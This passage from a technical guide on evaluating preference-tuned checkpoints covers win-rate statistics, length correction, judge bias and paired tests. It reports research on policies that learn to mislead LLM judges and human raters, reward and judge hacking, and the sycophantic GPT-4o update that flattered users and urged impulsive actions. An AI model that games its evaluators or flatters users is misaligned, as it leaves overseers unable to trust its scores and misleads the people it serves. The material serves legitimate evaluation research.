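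Converting a win rate to a lead is exact for a single pair of answers but not for an average over prompts. Suppose a checkpoint leads its opponent by 4 on half of the prompts and is level on the other half. It wins 98% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, so its overall win rate is 74%. Converting 74% gives a lead of 1.05, although the average lead is 2.

Average reward and win rate can even rank two checkpoints in opposite orders. A checkpoint that leads by 1.5 on every prompt has a lower average reward than the one just described, but it wins 82% of comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath note that, under the Bradley-Terry model, average reward equals the average log-odds of winning, up to a constant. A large lead on a few prompts can raise that average a lot but barely raise the win rate. Converted win rates are therefore a useful rough scale, but they can't replace measured rewards.

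### Why wins over the previous checkpoint do not add up

Under the Bradley-Terry model, reward differences add. Zhang and Ranganath calculate that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 77.8% of the time. Each checkpoint's win rate over the previous one would then be enough to calculate the total improvement, but real win rates often don't combine this way.

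Even a perfectly consistent judge can produce a chain of wins that leads nowhere. In this invented example, a judge scores three checkpoints' answers to three prompts:

| Prompt | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 on two prompts out of three, and checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 2 on two out of three, but checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 1 on only one. Every checkpoint has an average score of 2, so a run could have a 67% win rate against the previous checkpoint at every step without improving at all. This happens because a win rate measures how often one checkpoint's answer is better, but not by how much, so many small gains can hide a few large losses.

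Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a real example where the error goes the other way. They trained three versions of a Llama model with DPO, improving the preferred answers in the data each time. The second version beat the first on 52.7% of prompts, and the third beat the second on 52.1%. Under Bradley-Terry, the third should have beaten the first on about 54.8%, but it actually won on 58.6%. An inconsistent judge does not explain the gap, because a reward model scored the answers, and scores always give a consistent ranking on a single prompt. Sampling noise may explain part of it.

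Language-model judges can also be inconsistent, preferring response A to B, B to C, and C to A on the same prompt. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo for such non-transitive preferences, using responses from 20 models to the AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4 Turbo contradicted itself on 4.0% of prompts when the three models being compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself on 21–23% of prompts in both cases.

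Most of these contradictions cancel out over a whole set of prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no three models that beat one another in a circle. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It did so 72% of the time.

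Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings based on one fixed opponent are unreliable. When they ranked the models using each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent, only 20% kept the same position in every ranking. Two models with almost equal win rates can swap places after a tiny change, so this figure makes the problem look worse than it is. But neighbouring checkpoints are also almost equal, and GPT-4 Turbo's judgements were least consistent when models were that close. A difference of a few points between checkpoints could therefore depend on the choice of opponent.

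Better instructions to the judge do not seem to solve the problem. A structured checklist reduced the contradictions slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the contradictions. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes cleaning the data used to train judges, and cites Xu and colleagues' results as evidence that prompt changes bring limited gains. Judging each pair in both orders helped more, and for GPT-4 Turbo it reduced non-transitivity by 17–44% compared with showing each pair once in random order. Both judges that Xu and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less.

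When there are only a few checkpoints, a team can compare every pair, then fit one Bradley-Terry score per checkpoint so that the differences between scores match the observed win rates as closely as possible. Six checkpoints make 15 pairs, which at 805 prompts in both orders means 24,150 judgements, compared with 9,660 if each checkpoint is compared only with the same outside opponent. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer judgements, placing a new model among $M$ others with about $\log_2 M$ matches, each against a model of similar strength.

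In one experiment, the full tournament modestly improved agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes. With length control, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Fitted scores put the checkpoints on a single scale even when their wins form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so the observed win rates should appear beside the fitted ones.

### Length-controlled win rate

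Because judges often favour longer answers and DPO tends to produce them, a win rate can rise through length alone. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction that most preference-tuning papers now use. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form, if $p_i$ is the probability that the model wins on prompt $i$,

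$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a + b_i + c\,f(\Delta_i)$$

The term $a$ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, and $b_i$ is the effect of prompt $i$. $\Delta_i$ is the difference in length, and $f$ is an increasing function that equals zero when the lengths are equal. The length-controlled win rate is the average of $\sigma(a + b_i)$, which leaves the length term out. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

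Suppose an early checkpoint has an advantage of 0.2 on a typical prompt and gains another 0.4 from length. A later checkpoint has lost that advantage but gains 0.8 from length.

| Checkpoint | Advantage | Effect of length | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.2 | 0.4 | 65% | 55% |
| Later | 0 | 0.8 | 69% | 50% |

The plain win rate rises by 4 points while the corrected one falls by 5. Plotting average length would show when the two began to diverge.

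The correction removes whatever the regression attributes to length, so if a later checkpoint writes more because it covers more of the question, part of a true improvement disappears. It does not remove the effect of other habits that can sway a judge, such as heavy formatting or flattery. If a model's answers are longer than the opponent's by the same amount on every prompt, the length term becomes a constant, and the verdicts alone are not enough to separate it from $a$. Verdicts on answers of equal length are only predictions from the regression, because no judge has seen such answers.

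Correcting win rates for length brings rankings of different models closer to human votes. *RainbowPO* reports that rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.93 to 0.98, and among Xu and colleagues' 20 models it rose from 0.81 to 0.95. It is less clear how well the correction works for checkpoints of one model, because the length and quality of their answers may change together during training. A team should report the plain win rate, the corrected win rate and the average answer length. If the two win rates move in opposite directions between two checkpoints, people can compare a sample of answers of similar length from each.

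### Benchmarks and differing definitions

AlpacaEval 2 is the usual public test. In its standard form, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. Arena-Hard likewise compares each model with a fixed opponent. MT-Bench is often reported with them, but its judge scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10 and so does not produce a win rate.

AlpacaEval's prompts and its standard opponent both date from 2023. A strong model from 2026 would probably beat that opponent on most prompts, so the problem of a weak opponent returns. Researchers still use the prompts, but often with a different set-up. Barla and colleagues replaced both the opponent and the judge, and Yao and colleagues used text-davinci-003 as the opponent. Neither study's win rates are comparable with those on the public leaderboard, and Yao and colleagues point this out. A team following a single run has little need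 for an up-to-date leaderboard, provided it keeps its own copy of the prompts, the opponent's answers and the judge.

Papers also use "win rate" for quantities that don't involve a judge choosing between two answers:

| Study | What counts as a win | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Barla and colleagues | Llama-3-70B prefers the answer | Starting model |
| Ono and colleagues | The gold reward model scores the answer higher | Human-written summary |
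| Kim and colleagues | The best of eight answers gets a higher reward score | Another version of the model |
| Yao and colleagues, diagnostic test | A comparison of log-probabilities favours the trained model | Starting model |

Yao and colleagues' diagnostic test measures how well a model has learned its training signal. The test's labels come from evaluators in the same model family as those that selected the training data, and the test does not compare newly written answers. The DMAPO and SimPO models scored nearly the same, at 90.7% and 87.6%, although GPT-4o clearly preferred the DMAPO model's answers. Yao and colleagues rightly treat the test as a check on fit and rely on independent judges to assess quality.

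Comparing only the best of several answers from each model can reverse the result. Suppose one model's answers always score 1, while another's score 2 one time in five and 0 otherwise. If each model writes one answer, the second wins 20% of the time. If each writes eight and only the best counts, the second wins 83% of the time, because at least one of its eight answers usually scores 2. Yet a user who sees only one answer would get a better one from the first model 80% of the time. A team comparing checkpoints this way could also mistake a loss of variety for a loss of quality, or miss a growing number of bad answers.

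Kim and colleagues' win rates are also not independent of training, because the reward model that scored the answers had also selected the preferred answers in the training data. They checked for reward hacking with four standard benchmarks and saw no consistent sign of it. But accuracy on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model follows instructions, fell from 76.2% for the first version to 68.6% for the third, although the third had won 58.6% of its comparisons with the first.

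## When the judge behind the win rate is misled

A win rate measures a judge's preferences, but a team usually wants to know what users would prefer. Like a reward model's errors, a judge's can become more common as training moves the policy towards answers the judge overrates.

Let $q$ be the share of prompts on which careful people would prefer the checkpoint's answer to the opponent's. Let $s$ be the probability that the judge picks the checkpoint's answer when people prefer it, and $f$ the probability that the judge picks it when people prefer the opponent's. The judge's win rate is then

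$$w = s\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

In this invented example, the later checkpoint is worse, but its answers mislead the judge more often:

| Checkpoint | People prefer it ($q$) | $s$ | $f$ | Judge's win rate ($w$) | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60% | 85% | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| Later | 55% | 90% | 45% | 70% | 74% |

The win rate rises by about 9 points while the share that people prefer falls by 5. Judging more prompts would make the win rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. A team that knew $s$ and $f$ could recover $q$ as $(w-f)/(s-f)$, but both values have to come from the checkpoint being evaluated. Applying the earlier checkpoint's values to the later one gives 75%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected win rate of 70%.

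### When the judge shares the training signal's preferences

If the judge also labelled the training pairs, its win rate is a proxy score. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that when a language model supplies the labels, the policy optimises towards that model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. A different judge with similar preferences is not much safer, because a judge with the same blind spots will miss the resulting faults.

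*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a related judge, one that wrote a model's training answers, can inflate that model's win rate. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers. They then compared these students in pairs, using the two models that had written the pair's training answers as judges. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two judges' average is 50%, the student's win rate is about 62% with the related judge and 38% with the other.

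The score shrank as the link between the judge and the training data became weaker:

| Source of the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative in the judge's model family | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative in the same family | 2.8% |

These students learned by imitating answers, but in preference tuning the labelling model often only chooses between two existing answers. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini to label DPO pairs this way, the score was only 5.2%. For a win rate that averages 50% across the two judges, that still means 52.6% from one and 47.4% from the other, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

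For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero even when the students imitated their answers. This may be because neither judge favoured its own student, but the score only measures disagreement between the two judges, so it would also be near zero if they had the same preferences.

A judge can also influence a model without labelling any data, if the team uses its verdicts to choose the learning rate, $\beta$ or the checkpoint. Suppose 20 settings produce equally good models, but the judge's stylistic bias shifts their win rates with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 win rates will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Fresh prompts won't remove this error if the same judge scores the answers.

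*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) relies on a held-out check of this kind. It supports choosing checkpoints by held-out reward because the judge's scores rose on held-out questions as well as training questions. It acknowledges that it has no measurements of the judge's agreement with people or with a second judge.

### Judge errors under optimisation

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reviews research from 2023 which found that people approve flawed answers that are long, assertive or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. *PromptOps* (2026) lists biases towards long or fluent answers and towards answers from the judge's own model family, and warns that choosing a more capable judge does not by itself remove them.

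Style and formatting account for part of the leakage that Li and colleagues measured. When they had another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralise the style but keep the content, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. When the model neutralised the formatting instead, the score fell to 9.8%.

Such tests show that a bias exists, but not whether training makes it matter more. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) measured this on problems with checkable answers, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. One judge's acceptance rate for the policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%. Yet accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over seeds, did not rise by more than 3.7 points in any set-up. It stayed flat under a stronger judge and fell under weaker ones. One policy's accuracy fell from about 33% to 9% with one weak judge and to 2%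 with another.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same pattern in general chat. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then trained policies against those judges with GRPO. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the maximum of 9 from them on held-out prompts, but the gold judge's scores for those policies eventually fell steeply. Making the smaller judges larger delayed the decline and a KL penalty did not prevent it, much as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models.

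High initial agreement with the gold judge did not rule out over-optimisation. Before any policy training, the largest of these judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Giving it a rubric for each prompt raised this to 0.90, but policies trained against that judge still over-optimised. Liu and colleagues had measured agreement on answers from an existing dataset, which did not include the answers that the policies would later learn to write.

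Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got high scores from the gold judge. But one of these policies had learned to mislead that judge, and its answers also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

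The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

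Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because thumbs ratings were among its measures. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but users who enjoy agreement may favour an agreeable model on those measures too, a problem that testing more users would not have solved.

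Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

The case shows that aggregate preference scores can favour a model with a serious fault that a few experienced testers partly notice. OpenAI's account includes no scores for successive checkpoints, so it does not establish whether the fault appeared late in training or whether stopping earlier would have helped. It also does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

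### When people are misled

A tuned model's answers can also mislead human raters, who are the obvious check on an automatic judge. Wen and colleagues had people check a model's answers before and after PPO training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote programs. Raters had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and they could consult the passage or run the program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

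| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the model was trained, although correctness hardly improved. With the task-specific reward model, they did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full 3 minutes on questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer on programs after training.

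Later work casts doubt on whether this training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages very short. By GPT-4o's estimate, the policy lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was given no passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

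Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, but they also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original set-up it had ended near 50%. They conclude that the missing text fully explains the original failure, but another of their runs doesn't quite support this. When they went back to the short passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference.

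*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people with too little time to check a long source.

Raters in the human study accepted far more wrong answers after training, and the critique by Chandna and colleagues, who did not repeat the study, does not change that. The study is good evidence that a tuned model's errors can fool people who are trying to be accurate, but much weaker evidence that preference tuning has this effect when the policy and the reward model can see the information they need. The programming result may hold up better. The study's code cut off about a third of the programming problem statements, but Chandna and colleagues would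 be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Checking the judge, and what the checks cost

The check that takes the least compute is to have a judge from another model family compare the saved answers again. With 805 prompts and the answers shown in both orders, this takes 1,610 judgements per checkpoint and no new answers. The second judge should be unrelated to the first and to any model that wrote or labelled the training data. GPT-4.1 was not a fully separate check on gpt-oss-120b, for example, because OpenAI developed both. If two unrelated judges both find a late decline, it is probably real. Their agreement on an improvement is less convincing, because both may favour long answers.

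Rewriting the first judge's instructions is a less reliable remedy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjusting a judge of code quality against expert scores for 54 repositories. Stricter definitions, caps on scores for known defects and step-by-step verification did not raise the judge's accuracy beyond a plateau. In the last round, requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the experts by 9.3 percentage points, or five repositories, but its score still differed from theirs on almost half of the repositories.

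Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, programs with thorough tests and instructions that a script can verify, do not need a judge and are easy to rerun at every checkpoint. They cover only part of what preference tuning is for, so stable accuracy does not show that the model's tone or advice is still good. But if a judge accepts more and more answers to these tasks while accuracy stays flat, the judge has become less reliable on them.

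The measured gain in accuracy also depends on the sampling method. In two runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, accuracy rose by 13 and 23 points when the model sampled at a normal temperature, but hardly changed when it always took the most probable next token. Users who receive sampled answers would benefit, but the gain came from the model giving its most probable answers more consistently, and there was no clear sign that it had learned to solve more problems.

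To cover qualities that no script can check, people should compare the best-looking checkpoint directly with the last one, without knowing which is which or what the judge decided. At the rates Wen and colleagues paid for questions, $1.50 to $3 per verdict, 250 comparisons cost $375 to $750, take about 12 hours of rating, and give a standard error of about 3 points. Raters need enough time and access to sources, or they may fall for the same persuasive errors as the judge. Informal reading also helps. Liu and colleagues discovered what caused the high gold scores by inspecting outputs.

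Many teams compare their judge with people only once, and often on other models' answers. *PORTool* (2025) reports 94.37% agreement between its judge and human labels on about 700 outputs, but the outputs came from models such as Claude and Gemini, not from the policy in training. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) report strong agreement between blind human rankings and the judge that chose their DPO pairs. Agreement figures are most useful when teams measure them separately for early and late checkpoints.

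People's agreement with the judge also falls when the two answers become almost equally good, so at least two people should rate each pair. If agreement between people falls by as much, the pairs have probably just become harder. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a similar baseline for a judge that scored how harmful responses were. Three of its authors rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the human raters. These figures pool all the responses, so they do not show whether agreement changed during training.

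The direction of the judge's mistakes is more informative than its overall agreement with human raters. In the invented example, agreement falls from 81% to 74%. With 200 human-rated pairs per checkpoint, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the fall could easily be chance. In the same ratings, when people prefer the opponent's answer, the share of pairs where the judge picks the checkpoint's answer rises from 25% to 45%. The standard error of that rise is about 7 points, so it is much clearer evidence that the later checkpoint misleads the judge. At 3 minutes per pair, the 400 pairs would take each rater 20 hours.

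## Telling a real decline from random fluctuation

Win rates vary between checkpoints even when the judge is reliable and the policy's quality hasn't changed. Chance could hardly explain the fall from 71.8% to 53.2% in the DPO run described earlier, but it can easily produce a fall of 2 or 3 points.

### Where the movement comes from

To measure a source of movement, a team repeats the step that introduces it and keeps everything else fixed.

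| Source of movement | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts vary | Judge the same saved answers again |
| The policy samples different answers | Generate and judge new answers from the same checkpoint |
| The prompts are a small sample of what users might ask | Calculate a standard error, or use fresh prompts |
| Data order and starting weights depend on the training seed | Repeat the run with another seed |
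| Updates change the policy, but the change does not last | Average several answers per prompt at neighbouring checkpoints and see whether the difference remains |

The variation in win rate that evaluation noise doesn't explain comes from real changes in the policy. Suppose ten late checkpoints show no trend and their win rates have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, while ten repeated evaluations of one of them have a standard deviation of 1.2. Because variances add, changes in the policy account for a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.0^2 - 1.2^2} = 1.6$ points.

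Such changes are larger when the learning rate is high, because each update moves the weights further. With small batches, each update's direction depends on a few pairs, which may be unusual. In online training, the policy also writes new answers at every step, so two runs soon learn from different data. To find the cause, a team can start three short runs from the same checkpoint, lowering the learning rate in one, enlarging the batches in another, and replaying saved pairs in the third. If the win rate moves less in one run, the factor changed in that run was probably contributing.

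The simplest test of an evaluation is to compare a checkpoint with itself. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that when a model samples its answers, its scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model as a null test, because the true difference is zero. If such a test often finds a "decline", the error bars are too small. The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

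### The standard error of a win rate

If a checkpoint wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts and there are no ties, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the observed win rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. The evaluation sets that Yao and colleagues used cover a typical range of sizes:

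| Prompt set | Prompts | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| LMSYS-Chat | 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| Held-out | 129 | 4.4 points | ±8.6 points |

Even the smallest set of prompts can establish a large difference. On the 129 held-out prompts, the DMAPO model had a 62% win rate against the SimPO model, counting each tie as half a win. The standard error is 3.7 points, so the win rate is about three standard errors above 50%. The DMAPO model also won 64% against a model trained with ORPO and 66% against one trained with REINFORCE++. These three win rates are too close together to show which opponent was strongest.

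Claude Opus 4.7, judging the same 129 prompts, gave very similar results. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one judge, but it does not reduce the sampling error from using only 129 prompts. The 200 LMSYS-Chat prompts help with that because they are a separate sample, and the DMAPO model also won 62% against the SimPO model on them.

A "±" in a results table may not include the error from sampling prompts. Yao and colleagues report standard deviations over four training seeds, all tested on the same prompts. On their log-probability test, DPO scored 43.4 ± 2.1%. The test had 129 prompts, so the standard error from prompt sampling alone is 4.4 points, twice the reported figure.

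Judging each pair in both orders gives 1,610 verdicts on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, but the two verdicts on a prompt are not independent. Putting $n = 1{,}610$ into the formula can therefore make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.4. Averaging the two verdicts and treating each prompt as one observation fixes this. Ignoring such groups can cause a much larger error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

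### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

Suppose an early checkpoint wins 64% of 805 prompts and a later one wins 60%. If the two win rates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36 + 0.60 \times 0.40}{805}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

The 4-point fall would then be only 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time. But both checkpoints answered the same prompts, and the results on each prompt contain more information:

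| | Later checkpoint wins | Later checkpoint loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier checkpoint wins** | 403 | 112 |
| **Earlier checkpoint loses** | 80 | 210 |

On 613 prompts both checkpoints had the same result, so only the other 192 can separate them. A paired test uses the difference $d_i$ on each prompt, which is 1 if only the earlier checkpoint wins, −1 if only the later one wins, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is $(112-80)/805$, or 4.0 points, and its standard error is

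$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{805}\left[\frac{112+80}{805} - \left(\frac{112-80}{805}\right)^2\right]} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

The decline is now 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the decline is 0.6 to 7.3 points, whereas the unpaired interval ran from −0.8 to 8.7 and included zero.

This calculation assumes no ties. With ties, or with verdicts averaged over both orders, $d_i$ can also be ½ or −½, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

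Overlapping error bars therefore do not rule out a decline. The separate 95% intervals here, 60.7–67.3% and 56.6–63.4%, overlap, yet the paired test shows a difference. Barla and colleagues draw their win-rate curves with shaded bands for the standard error across prompts. Readers cannot run a paired test from these bands because they do not show which prompts each checkpoint won. Saving the verdict on every prompt makes the test possible later.

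Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. In most of these tests, the paired standard error was close to the standard error of a single model's score, as it is here (both are 1.7 points). The single-model standard error is therefore a useful rough estimate of the paired one when only the averages are available, although Wang did not check this on win rates.

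### Sampling several answers per prompt

The error in a paired comparison comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from the sampling of answers. Wang found that answer sampling usually contributed more, so averaging several answers per prompt can make the comparison much more precise.

In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by over two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. With 805 prompts, sampling four answers to each would cut the standard error from 1.8 to 1.2 points.

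Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, although it would take less computation. If the model in this example always gave its most probable answer, it would succeed on half of the questions and fail on the other half every time. Repeated evaluations would agree perfectly, but the standard error would still be 1.8 points, and extra answers to the same questions could not reduce it. Barla and colleagues use the model's most probable answers for their win-rate curves, so the variation between repeats of their evaluation would understate its uncertainty.

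Wang points out that every checkpoint in a run answers the same prompts, so the jitter in a training curve reflects answer sampling and changes in the weights, but not the choice of prompts. A smooth curve can therefore consistently favour one checkpoint over another even though a different set of prompts might reverse the order.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

People usually notice a decline by comparing the latest checkpoint with the best one so far, but chance has probably raised the best one's measured win rate. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high. At a true win rate of 50%, that is 2.7 percentage points with 805 prompts and 6.8 with 129.

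The last checkpoint's win rate has no such bias, so a flat run will on average appear to have lost 2.7 points since its peak. A paired test does not fix this, because it is valid only if the team chose the two checkpoints before seeing the results. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the team compares the highest-scoring one with the last, a test designed to give a false decline 2.5% of the time will give one about 13% of the time.

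Testing every pair of checkpoints is no better. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that $K$ models make $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and even if all the checkpoints are equally good, about two pairs will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The paper instead fits one statistical model to all the scores, with a separate effect for each question.

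Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the bias. If the prompts happen to suit the policy, every checkpoint's win rate is too high, but this doesn't affect which checkpoint comes first. Only errors that differ between checkpoints can affect that. In the 64% and 60% example, the two checkpoints' results had a correlation of about 0.5. With the same correlation among ten equally good checkpoints, the bias would be about 1.9 points instead of 2.7.

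To remove the bias, the team can choose the apparent peak on one set of prompts and then evaluate it on a fresh set. Luck on the first set does not carry over to new prompts, answers and verdicts. For a fair comparison, the later checkpoints must answer the fresh prompts too.

A checkpoint may be really better than its neighbours because its last few training batches happened to help. It will then do well on fresh prompts too, so testing on them can't rule out this kind of luck. The checkpoint is worth keeping, but the lower scores that follow may only be a return to the run's usual level. A second training run is needed to show whether quality tends to fall at that stage.

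### How much scores vary between checkpoints and seeds

The most detailed measurements of how much scores vary between checkpoints come from pretraining. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The highest and lowest accuracy differed by 1.7 points. If this variation was random and roughly normal, its standard deviation was about 0.4 points, and a gap of this size is normal across 30 checkpoints.

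They trained 20 more models, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. If a benchmark's scores varied more between these runs, they also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run. A team that can train with only one seed can therefore use its late checkpoints to get some idea of which evaluations are noisy. In preference tuning, it would first have to subtract any trend from the scores, or it would count a real decline as noise.

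Several 2026 papers on preference tuning report small differences between seeds. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points in benchmark scores across three seeds, for both ordinary DPO and its own variant. Yao and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points in the AlpacaEval win rate for each of the eight methods they tested.

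The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because the opponent was so weak that seven of the eight win rates were above 95%. SimPO's win rate was 95.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same variation would be about 3 points near a win rate of 50%. Each run also generated new answers, so some of the variation may come from sampling rather than training.

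*CaveBench* (2026) shows that variation between seeds can depend on the method. On its test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2%. Two runs of KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, scored 47.8% and 50.3%. The KTO runs scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions, but both scored 14.5% on another group. Overall scores can therefore understate how much seeds differ on some questions, although a gap of 6.5 points on 200 questions could be partly chance.

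*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also found that the spread between seeds differed widely across set-ups. It trained models with five pipelines, using three seeds for each, and measured their agreement with a political party's positions. The typical spread was about six times as large in the most variable combination of model and pipeline as in the least variable. DPO generally reduced the spread.

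Variation between training runs can exceed the usual error bar. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed, which altered the data order and part of the starting weights. Each trained model gave its most probable answers to the same benchmark, so all the variation in scores came from training. That variation was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

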